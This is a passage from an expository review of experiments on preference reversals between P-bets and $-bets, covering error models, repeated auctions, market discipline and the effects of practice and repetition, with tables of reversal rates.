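This contrast is fairly general. In 2010 Berg and colleagues re-evaluated the existing experiments and found that real payment hardly changes the total number of reversals but brings choices and prices closer together. In their 2013 paper, they added groups of their own to test whether the money itself was responsible. Because experimenters who pay subjects for the outcome of a bet also have to play it, the new experiment included subjects who saw the bets played but earned a flat fee regardless of the outcome.

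| Subjects | Answers | P-bet chosen | P-bet priced higher | All reversals | Do slips fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiments, no payment by outcome | 4,644 | 52.4% | 31.8% | 40.9% | No |
| Earlier experiments, payment by outcome | 3,185 | 41.1% | 28.4% | 36.2% | Yes |
| New group, flat fee, bets not played | 134 | 67.2% | 39.6% | 41.0% | No |
| New group, flat fee, bets played | 141 | 60.3% | 49.6% | 39.0% | Yes |

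The difference between the two P-bet columns is the share of standard reversals minus the share of non-standard ones. Payment reduced it from 20.6 percentage points to 12.7, and merely playing the bets reduced it from 27.6 to 10.6. Berg and colleagues suggest that people treat the outcomes as a score even when the score is worth nothing.

The two new groups are small. The drop from 27.6 to 10.6 points is about 2.4 standard errors if one treats all 275 answers as independent, which would make it statistically significant. But each subject answered for up to six pairs, and answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker.

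Another set of experiments gave people a reason to strongly prefer one bet. Subjects played for points that determined their chance of winning a cash prize, and the experimenters set the conversion from points to chances so that it rewarded caution for some subjects and risk-taking for others. When caution was rewarded, only 16.4% of answers were reversals, as one would expect if people make errors mostly when they hardly care which bet they get. But when risk-taking was rewarded, the rate was 37.2%, no lower than usual.

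### Why an exact fit proves little

The four shares must add up to 100%, so an experiment gives only three independent numbers, and the model has three unknowns to fit them. An exact fit is therefore weak evidence for the model, though it isn't guaranteed, since the model failed to fit the 1971 data. Braga stresses that such a test can reject the model but never confirm it.

A rival model with three unknowns reproduces the four shares in Grether and Plott's data just as well. It assumes that nobody makes mistakes in choosing. In this model, 36.3% of answers come from people who prefer the P-bet, of whom 72.6% overprice the $-bet, and 13.2% of the others overprice the P-bet. The model could also reproduce the 1971 data. But it attributes reversals to errors in pricing, whereas the two-error-rate model attributes them mostly to errors in choosing.

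The estimates are also hard to believe. If *r* is 0.32 and a subject who errs in choosing is picking at random, she must be picking at random 64% of the time, because half of her random picks will be right by luck. Yet she ranks the same bets correctly by price 92% of the time, although naming two prices looks like the harder task. For the group that watched the bets being played without payment, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with no errors in choosing and a 39% error rate in pricing. Nothing in the model explains why the errors should shift from one task to the other.

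Repeated choices offer a more direct check. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, 184 people faced the same pair of bets eight times, with other questions in between. With a slip rate of 32%, fewer than 5% of them would have picked the same bet all eight times, but 144 (78%) did. The bets differed from Grether and Plott's, and some people may have remembered their earlier answers, but such steady choices are hard to reconcile with a slip rate that high.

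To see what remained after averaging out the noise, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the value the same people placed on each bet in two ways. One estimate came from dozens of choices between the bet and various sums of cash, and the other was the median of four values that people stated directly. The P-bet gave an 80% chance of £12 and the $-bet a 25% chance of £50.

| How they valued the bets | Standard reversals | Non-standard reversals | Average value of P-bet | Average value of $-bet |
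|---|---|---|---|---|
| From repeated choices | 12 | 1 | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Stated directly | 117 | 1 | £8.87 | £18.32 |

Random error can't easily explain why eighty-five people chose the P-bet every time yet valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most the P-bet can pay. The values people stated did vary, especially for the $-bet, but around a figure far above the one their choices implied.

Loomes and Pogrebna also warn against the opposite mistake of treating noise as bias. They imagine 100 people who are on average indifferent between two bets and a sum of cash, but whose answers vary. If the experimenter offers somewhat more cash than that sum, 12 or 13 people will make circular choices in the direction of a standard reversal and only 2 or 3 in the other direction. An experimenter using a conventional test would conclude that the effect is systematic. Some of the circular choices that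 Tversky and his colleagues counted could have arisen this way.

### Preferences that vary from moment to moment

Perhaps people's tastes vary and they make no mistakes. Braga developed a model in which each person has a collection of rankings and draws one at random for every decision. Suppose someone has two equally likely moods. In the first, the P-bet is worth $1 to her and the $-bet $2; in the second, they are worth $3 and $4. She always chooses the $-bet, because she prefers it in both moods. But she prices the bets separately, so a quarter of the time she will produce a non-standard reversal by pricing the P-bet at $3 in the second mood and the $-bet at $2 in the first.

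In principle, this lets choices and prices differ widely. Someone who chooses the P-bet half the time might price it higher anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5% of the time. But the extreme cases require very odd sets of moods, such as valuing a nearly safe bet at £1, £3 or £5 with equal probability. When Braga simulated a more ordinary spread of attitudes to risk, the two percentages never differed by more than 20 points and usually differed by less than 10.

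Braga then fitted the model to five well-known sets of answers, two of them from subjects who played for real stakes. Two of the sets, both from experiments with imaginary stakes, failed a fairly lenient version of the test. The other three, including both with real stakes, passed that version but failed when he required the chance of pricing the P-bet higher to be at least 78% of the chance of choosing it. He admits that this threshold is a matter of judgement. He concludes that there is no evidence so far that varying preferences explain the phenomenon.

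### Noise and the form of the question

Random slips and the form of the question may both contribute to reversals. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, compared two ways of valuing bets. In the usual task, subjects stated a money price under the BDM procedure. In the other, they started with a sum of cash and stated what chance of winning a fixed prize would be just as good. Each of the 60 subjects made 90 decisions, and Collins and James fitted a model in which slips become rarer as the difference between two options grows.

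| Form of the answer | Standard reversals | Predicted | Non-standard reversals | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money price | 45.0% | 20.6% | 2.7% | 20.3% |
| Chance of winning | 17.0% | 22.9% | 10.3% | 9.6% |

(Each pair in the second task allowed only one kind of reversal, so the useful comparison is between each figure and its prediction.)

When subjects valued bets in money, the model predicted a total reversal rate of 41%, fairly close to the actual 48%, but missed the pattern of reversals completely. It did much better when they valued bets in chances of winning. Noise therefore seems able to explain the reversals that remain when nobody has to name a price, and something about money prices produces the rest.

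When stating chances, subjects reversed less often, but they also more often rated a bet above another that had the same prize and better odds. The drop in reversals therefore did not mean they were more careful. Collins and James suggest that errors in this task happen to run in the same direction as errors in choosing, so the answers agree more often without being more sensible. Similarly, if reversals fall after a money pump, subjects may be answering more sensibly, or their errors may just agree more often.

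They also estimated each subject's attitude to risk and degree of randomness separately for each task. Subjects who answered erratically in one task tended to do so in the others, but caution in one task did not predict caution in another. This fits poorly with the idea that subjects have stable preferences with added noise, because their randomness was more consistent across tasks than their attitude to risk.

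### Indifference

Someone who picks different bets on different occasions may be indifferent between them. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested this using only choices, not prices. Their 308 subjects in Britain and Germany chose from each of 15 sets of lotteries five times, and could postpone a choice at a small expected cost.

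If switching counts as indifference, 26% of the subjects made all 75 decisions in line with a single ranking, and more than half of these did so only because ties were allowed. The rest, over 70% of all subjects, made choices that contradicted each other in ways that ties couldn't explain. Indifference accounts for part of the inconsistency among choices. It explains less about preference reversals, since a subject who is truly indifferent between two bets should price them equally, leaving a trader no profit.

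Subjects also became more consistent without losing money or receiving any feedback. The share consistent with a strict ranking rose from 34% in the first round of 15 decisions to 57.5% in the last. This fits the idea that people make fewer slips as a task becomes familiar, though some may have worked out what they wanted along the way.

### Three reversal rates from one experiment

How common reversals seem depends on what one divides by. For Grether and Plott's subjects who played for money, the table in Berg and colleagues allows three answers:

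- Subjects reversed after 72.6% of their P-bet choices. (The figure of 70% given earlier is probably lower because it includes pairs with equal prices.)
- They reversed after 13.2% of their $-bet choices.
- They reversed on 34.7% of all pairs.

Braga shows why the contrast between 72.6% and 13.2% can mislead, though many researchers have read it as strong evidence of bias. If subjects chose by tossing a coin, and their prices, independently of the coin, favoured the $-bet 80% of the time, they would reverse after 80% of their P-bet choices and 20% of their $-bet choices. That contrast would reflect only how often they priced the $-bet higher.

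This weakens Grether and Plott's conclusion that real money made reversals more common, because that conclusion rests on the share of P-bet choices. When Braga tested his model on their subjects' answers, it was somewhat harder to reject for answers given for money than for those given for a flat fee.

Total reversals fall whether subjects become less biased or just more careful. A better measure for detecting bias is the share of all answers that are standard reversals minus the share that are non-standard reversals, which is about 18 percentage points here. Researchers disagree on which measure to report, and Braga notes that Harrison published no breakdown by type.

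### Which answer should change after a loss

If reversals are slips, a money pump could reduce their total by making subjects more careful, without changing anyone's preferences. Using the estimates for Grether and Plott's paid group, if losing money made subjects twice as careful in choosing, *r* would fall from 0.32 to 0.16 and reversals would drop from 35% of answers to 21%. That is about as large as the drop in the 1985 arbitrage treatment.

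But on these estimates 88% of subjects prefer the $-bet, and about three-quarters of all P-bet choices are slips. More careful subjects should therefore choose the $-bet more often, with P-bet choices falling from 36% to 24%, and keep their prices the same. In the experiments by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, subjects mainly lowered their price for the $-bet instead. Slips may still explain some reversals, but this correction suggests that high prices for the $-bet also contributed.

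An experimenter could test whether losses make subjects more careful or change how they value the bets by asking every question several times before and after the losses. If subjects only become more careful, their repeated answers should agree more often, while their typical price for each bet stays the same. If the typical price of the $-bet falls, they have changed how they value it.

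## Whether consistency lasts or appears without a money pump

A subject in a money pump repeats a task, sees the results and loses money, so it is hard to tell which of these changes her answers. An auction can provide the repetition and the results without the cycle of trades, so she doesn't lose money for being inconsistent.

The competing views predict different results. If Plott is right, trading should bring people's prices into line with their choices. If subjects in a money pump only learn to avoid the trader's trap, they have no reason to stop reversing in an auction, where there is no trap. If reversals are mistakes, practice should make both standard and non-standard reversals rarer.

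### Five auctions in a row

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, reported the auctions that Plott used as evidence. Braga describes the design and gives the rates. In groups of five, each subject wrote down the price at which she would sell a bet. The experimenters bought the bet from the subject who asked the lowest price, but paid her the second-lowest price. The other four subjects played the bet. As in the BDM procedure, a seller does best to ask what the bet is worth to her. Each group held five consecutive auctions for each bet and saw the results after each one. Then each subject chose between the two bets.

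Some subjects took part in a clock auction instead, in which the price on offer fell steadily until only one seller was left. Others used the BDM procedure five times. These are the results for subjects who earned money according to their decisions:

| How subjects priced the bets | Standard reversals, share of P-bet choices | Non-standard reversals, share of $-bet choices | All reversals, share of pairs |
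|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, first time | 75.0% | 8.3% | 48% |
| Second-price auction, fifth time | 27.8% | 33.3% | 30% |
| Clock auction, first time | 62.1% | 72.7% | 65% |
| Clock auction, fifth time | 31.0% | 63.6% | 40% |
| BDM procedure, first time | 72.7% | 11.1% | 45% |
| BDM procedure, fifth time | 40.0% | 0% | 20% |

In the second-price auction, the usual asymmetry between standard and non-standard reversals had disappeared by the fifth round. Out of 60 choices, standard reversals fell from 27 to 10, while non-standard ones rose from 2 to 8. The asymmetry disappeared partly because some subjects had begun to contradict themselves in the other direction. A trader could still have made money on 18 of the 60 pairs.

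Cox and Grether credit repetition, feedback and market experience. Braga remarks that repetition and feedback seem not to have been enough, because the BDM group had both and its reversals stayed lopsided. But that group made only 20 choices at the fifth stage, and the lopsidedness consists of four standard reversals and no non-standard ones. If both kinds were equally likely, four reversals would all be standard one time in 16. The BDM group also ended with the lowest total of the three, so a trader would have found it the least profitable. (Its first-time figures come from a larger set of 60 choices.)

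The clock auction produced both kinds of reversal at similar rates from the start. Braga counts this in favour of the psychologists, because a subject watching the price fall keeps choosing between the bet and a sum of money, and never has to work out a price by starting from the prize. Subjects paid a flat fee, however, showed the usual pattern in this auction, with standard reversals after 92.9% of P-bet choices at first and 71.4% at the end. Cox and Grether think these subjects got bored. The price started at the prize and fell by 5 cents a second, so a bet with a $16 prize took four minutes to reach $4, and a subject with nothing at stake might well drop out early.

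### How market prices can pull answers into line

Cox and Grether noticed that their subjects' prices followed the previous market price. Loomes and colleagues call this a shaping effect, in which people move their prices towards market prices they have seen, even when those prices carry no relevant information. For example, a subject who already knows a bet's odds and prizes learns nothing about what it is worth to her from what four strangers would accept for it.

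Shaping could produce Cox and Grether's results even if no subject learned anything about the bets. Suppose five subjects start with the prices below and, after each auction, move their prices halfway towards the market price, the second-lowest of the five.

| Bet | Prices in the first auction | Market price | Prices in the fifth auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $2.00, $3.00, $6.00, $8.00, $9.00 | $3.00 | $2.94, $3.00, $3.19, $3.31, $3.38 |
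| P-bet | $3.20, $3.40, $3.60, $3.80, $4.00 | $3.40 | $3.39, $3.40, $3.41, $3.43, $3.44 |

Prices for the P-bet start close together, because nobody can sensibly ask much more than its $4 prize, so they hardly move. Prices for the $-bet are widely scattered, and the second-lowest is far below most of them. Across the columns, three of the five subjects start by pricing the $-bet higher, but by the fifth auction all five price the P-bet higher. A subject who chooses the P-bet then looks consistent, while one who chooses the $-bet commits a non-standard reversal. Standard reversals fell and non-standard ones rose in the same way in Cox and Grether's second-price auction.

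The direction of the drift depends entirely on the rule for setting the market price. If the market price were the middle one of the five, the same subjects would drift towards $6.00 and $3.60, and all of them would end up pricing the $-bet higher.

Loomes and colleagues cite some direct evidence of such drift. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler held repeated auctions for coffee mugs in groups of ten. Under a second-price rule, buyers' prices rose from round to round and sellers' prices fell. Under a ninth-price rule, which sets the price at the other end of the range, both trends reversed. But List and Shogren found only a small drift when they auctioned sandwiches with varying risks of food poisoning, and it disappeared when people had fuller information about the sandwiches.

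Braga proposes another explanation, that subjects may have lowered their prices for the $-bet because they had experienced losses. Four out of five subjects played the bet in every auction. Under the BDM procedure, with offers of up to $9.99, a subject would have had to ask about $8 to face the same chance of playing. One of Cox and Grether's two pairs was the familiar $4 and $16 pair, and someone who plays that $-bet three times has a 97% chance of losing at least once. Their regressions show that the possible loss did not affect subjects' first prices but did affect the later ones. Lowering prices in response to losses would be closer to what Plott means by learning than copying a market price is.

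### A market in which nobody plays the bets

To keep shaping out of the results, Loomes and colleagues used the median price in each group, so that any drift would pull both high and low prices towards the centre. Their 175 students traded in 33 groups of five or seven. The P-bet gave an 81% chance of £4 and the $-bet a 19% chance of £18, with expected values of £3.24 and £3.42. For each bet, every student took part in six rounds of selling auctions and six rounds of buying auctions, and then chose between the bets. The computer asked students yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would pay £6, because people find these easier than naming a highest or lowest price and are less tempted to haggle. No one played a bet until the end, when one randomly drawn decision counted for real.

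The experiment tests what Loomes and colleagues call the market discipline hypothesis. It says that as people repeat a market, they correct the errors that have cost them something. Suppose a student asks £6 for a $-bet that is really worth £3 to her. Whether she pays for this error depends on where the market price falls:

| Market price | Result of asking £6 | Result of asking £3 | What the error costs her |
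|---|---|---|---|
| £2.50 | She keeps the bet | She keeps the bet | Nothing |
| £4.50 | She keeps the bet | She sells it for £4.50 | £1.50 |
| £7.00 | She sells it for £7.00 | She sells it for £7.00 | Nothing |

Her error makes her worse off only when the market price falls between what she asks and what the bet is worth to her. If the price settles at £4.50, she can cut her asking price to £4.40, sell every time and never find out that the bet is worth only £3 to her. So the hypothesis predicts that the market price will end up right, because the trader who sets it can't be far wrong without losing by it, but not that everyone will end up naming the right price. Shaping can't disturb the prediction about the market price, since the others drift towards the price this trader is already at.

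One anomaly did fade. In the first round, students asked on average £1.46 more to sell the $-bet than they would pay to buy it. By the sixth round the gap was 53 pence, and for the P-bet it had shrunk from 60 pence to 40. Among the median traders, who set the prices, neither gap was significantly different from zero by the end. Reversals hardly changed:

| Prices used | Standard, round 1 | Standard, round 6 | Non-standard, round 1 | Non-standard, round 6 |
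|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Buying prices | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

Total reversals rose slightly with both kinds of price, from 59 to 61 and from 49 to 53. Market discipline should have made them less frequent as well as less lopsided.

In the first round of selling, the median traders priced the $-bet at 1.62 times the P-bet, and by the sixth round the ratio had fallen to 1.27. In the buying auctions it was 1.27 in both rounds. Trading seems to have removed the extra overpricing that came from being a seller, but not the overpricing that buyers shared. After six rounds, the average student still valued the $-bet above its expected value, whether buying or selling, even though most people are cautious when they choose between gambles.

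Loomes and colleagues also looked at students whose prices for both bets were within 50 pence of the market price, since market discipline should have affected them first. In the last round of selling, 17 of these 58 students made standard reversals and 5 made non-standard ones. Only the comparison of whole groups supports the hypothesis at all. In the first round of selling, 10 of the 33 groups mostly chose the P-bet but set a higher market price for the $-bet. By the sixth round only 3 did, and 2 reversed the other way. In the buying auctions, the corresponding number rose from 5 to 8. These counts are too small for a useful test.

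The students practised pricing the bets but chose between them only once. Loomes and colleagues doubt that more practice at choosing would have removed the conflict. In experiments with long series of choices between gambles, people tend to become more cautious, which would mean more P-bet choices and, if prices stayed the same, more standard reversals.

Trading shrank the gap between buying and selling prices but did not reduce preference reversals. Loomes and colleagues suggest that students ask too much as sellers partly because they misunderstand the auction and try to haggle, and that they soon learn haggling doesn't help. Being used to trading a bet may also make people less reluctant to part with it. But a student who prices a long shot by starting from its £18 prize already understands the auction. She learns the market price and whether she has sold, and neither gives her a reason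 to compare the two bets. The differences between individual students' buying and selling prices also remained almost as spread out as before. Loomes and colleagues think this suggests that many students had only a rough range of values in mind for each bet and that trading didn't make it more precise.

The results differ from Cox and Grether's for at least two possible reasons. The median price removed the downward pull of the second-lowest price, and the students saw no wins or losses between rounds. The experiment can't show which mattered more.

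### When prices keep falling

In his review, Braga proposes a test of whether auctions make people more rational or only change the prices they ask. It would run Cox and Grether's second-price auction alongside one that pays the second-highest price asked. If auctions promote rational decisions in general, reversals should fade in both. If subjects instead follow market prices, or lower their price for a bet only after playing it, reversals should persist in the auction that pays the second-highest price, because that price is high and most subjects sell.

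*Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reported two experiments with repeated auctions. There was little sign that subjects followed market prices (shaping), but strong evidence that they lowered their own prices after a bad outcome. This makes shaping a less likely explanation for Cox and Grether's results than Braga's earlier suggestion about playing the bets.

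Exposure to the market first removed the usual pattern of reversals. More surprisingly, further exposure produced the opposite pattern, in which non-standard reversals predominated.

A simple rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a subject starts by pricing the $-bet at $6 and the P-bet at $3.80, cuts a bet's price by 10% whenever she loses on it, and never raises it again. With a 25/36 chance of losing on the $-bet and a 1/36 chance on the P-bet, her average prices would be:

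| Times she has played each bet | $-bet | P-bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.00 | $3.80 |
| 5 | $4.19 | $3.75 |
| 7 | $3.63 | $3.73 |
| 10 | $2.92 | $3.70 |

If she prefers the P-bet, her answers become consistent around the seventh play and stay that way. If she prefers the $-bet, they are consistent at first and become inconsistent at the same point. An experimenter who stopped after seven plays would report that experience had nearly closed the gap between the two prices, while one who continued to ten would report a new anomaly. Real subjects presumably follow a less rigid rule and raise their prices after a good win. Still, if losses impress them more than wins, their price for a bet that loses more than two-thirds of the time will tend to fall.

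Cox and Grether stopped their auctions at five rounds, and by then non-standard reversals had risen from 2 to 8. This seriously weakens the case for treating the fifth round as the end of learning.

### Consistent answers without trading losses

People sometimes give consistent answers the first time, without practice or losses. Braga describes two experiments by the Swedish economist Peter Bohm in 1994. In one, 26 students who wanted to buy a used car stated which of two they preferred, a dull but reliable Volvo or an Opel with red plush upholstery, and bid for both in a real auction. Twenty-two bid more for the car they preferred and the other four bid the same for both, so none reversed. But the students had five days to think about a single pair of cars, and the Opel is a doubtful example of a $-bet, since its attractions are no easier to convert into money than the Volvo's.

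In Bohm's other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, finance students and bank employees compared 1,000 kronor in three months with 1,200 kronor in fifteen months. When the payments were imaginary, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one, while fewer than 15% of the others reversed in the opposite direction. In a group of 32 students who bid for real claims, the corresponding figures were 15% and 18%. Real money alone had made little difference to Grether and Plott's subjects, so familiarity with finance may also have mattered. A group of financial novices bidding for real payments might have shown whether it did, but Bohm's experiment did not include one.

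Practice alone can also make people more consistent. In 1971 Harold Lindman found that subjects' prices had moved closer to their choices by the sixth time they did his experiment. Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects also improved with practice, but only at choosing.

In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (2018), Kim and Hoffman reported a test with 77 people recruited on a university campus, using the $4 and $16 bets described at the start. Before 42 of the subjects made any decisions, Kim and Hoffman drew a ball from a bingo cage ten times for each bet, and the subjects wrote down each result. The other 35 saw no draws. All the subjects chose between the bets and priced each one by going down a list of 21 prices and saying whether they would sell at each. One decision counted for real.

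| | Watched the draws | Did not watch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P-bet and priced it higher | 19 | 7 |
| Chose the P-bet and priced the $-bet higher | 7 | 9 |
| Chose the $-bet and priced it higher | 9 | 12 |
| Chose the $-bet and priced the P-bet higher | 1 | 2 |
| Stated equal prices or no preference | 6 | 5 |

Leaving out equal prices, standard reversals followed 56% of P-bet choices among subjects who didn't watch the draws and 27% among those who did. Non-standard reversals were low in both groups, at 14% and 10%. An earlier working paper by Kim and Hoffman concluded that watching removed preference reversals. The published version is more cautious, because there were still seven standard reversals and only one non-standard one among those who watched. The halving of the standard rate is also uncertain with so few subjects. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would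 occur by chance about 10% of the time. More of the subjects who watched chose the P-bet, so standard reversals fell less as a share of all subjects, from 26% to 17%.

The subjects who watched the draws had prices that matched their choices because they priced the P-bet implausibly high. Among subjects who chose the P-bet, those who hadn't seen the draws priced it at $3.94 on average and the $-bet at $4.26. Those who had seen them priced the $-bet at $4.41 and the P-bet at $5.16, although the P-bet can't pay more than $4. Muddled answers may explain some of this. Nine subjects filled in a price list inconsistently, and Kim and Hoffman recorded an asking price of $9.99 for those who kept a bet at high prices but sold it at low ones. They report that leaving out all nine doesn't change the general findings.

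Kim and Hoffman suggest that people normally give too much weight to the 1/36 chance of losing $1 on the P-bet, and that watching the draws corrects this. But someone who ignored that chance would value the bet at $4, so the explanation can't account for an average above $5. Ten draws would also show no loss about three times in four, which could lead people to ignore the risk instead of weighing it properly.

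Unlike subjects in the repeated auctions of Braga and colleagues, the watchers didn't switch to the opposite reversal. Kim and Hoffman think a loss may make a stronger impression on someone who owns the bet.

### Bets described as played many times

Wedell and Bockenholt changed neither the subjects' experience nor their incentives. They told students to imagine playing each bet once, 10 times or 100 times, and asked for the usual choices and prices. Nobody played anything. The counts, leaving out pairs with equal prices, give these shares of all answers:

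| Students | Imagined plays | Standard reversals | Non-standard reversals | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (55) | 1 | 52% | 4% | 56% |
| First experiment (55) | 10 | 29% | 10% | 39% |
| Second experiment (90) | 1 | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| Second experiment (90) | 10 | 29% | 11% | 40% |
| Second experiment (90) | 100 | 24% | 16% | 40% |

With 100 plays, the asymmetry between standard and non-standard reversals was no longer statistically significant. Total reversals fell significantly in the first experiment but not in the second, where going from 10 plays to 100 only replaced some standard reversals with non-standard ones.

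With more plays, choices and prices moved towards each other, as students more often chose the $-bet and more often priced the P-bet above it. Wedell and Bockenholt explain the choices by proposing that people first rule out any bet that will probably leave them with too little. One of their $-bets gave a 19% chance of $42. Someone who plays it once will probably get nothing, but the chance of getting nothing drops to 12% over ten plays and almost to zero over a hundred, so she no longer has a reason to rule it out. Consistent with this, most students said that the number of plays affected their answers, usually because it changed the chance of winning.

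The psychologist Lola Lopes objected that a bet played 100 times is a different bet. For the $4 and $16 pair, the standard deviation of the average result per play falls from about 82 cents to 8 cents for the P-bet, and from about $8 to 80 cents for the $-bet. Repetition removes much of the difference in risk that experimenters build into the pairs to produce reversals. Wedell and Bockenholt reply that the usual definitions of a preference reversal refer only to probabilities and prizes, not to how widely the results spread.

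### Which view each result favours

The standard reversals in Cox and Grether's second-price auction support Plott's view that subjects discover their preferences with practice. The rise in non-standard reversals counts against it, because a subject who is finding out what she wants has no reason to start contradicting herself in the other direction. That rise also counts against the idea that practice simply reduces slips, although slips alone could produce the nearly equal numbers of standard and non-standard reversals in the fifth round.

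The results of Loomes and colleagues fit the loss-avoidance view best. The gap between students' buying and selling prices shrank, which shows that they learned how to trade, but they kept reversing in a market where nobody exploited reversals. Random error explains these results poorly, since after six rounds of practice the total number of reversals was no lower and the asymmetry was still significant.

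The auctions run by Braga and colleagues are the strongest evidence against discovered preferences. If subjects had discovered a stable ranking, their answers should have stayed consistent as they gained experience. Instead, their prices for the $-bet kept reacting to bad outcomes, which suggests that people construct prices from their recent outcomes. This supports the constructed-preference account behind the loss-avoidance view, even though no trader was money-pumping the subjects.

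Bohm's results with real payments support Plott's expectation that motivated people are consistent about things they understand. Kim and Hoffman's subjects gave more consistent answers after seeing outcomes that cost them nothing, but the price of $5.16 for a $4 bet makes this weak support for Plott. Wedell and Bockenholt's students had no outcomes to learn from, so the change in their answers supports the view that the form of the question shapes the preference. At 100 plays, 80 standard and 54 non-standard reversals remained, which is close enough to even that random error could account for many of them.
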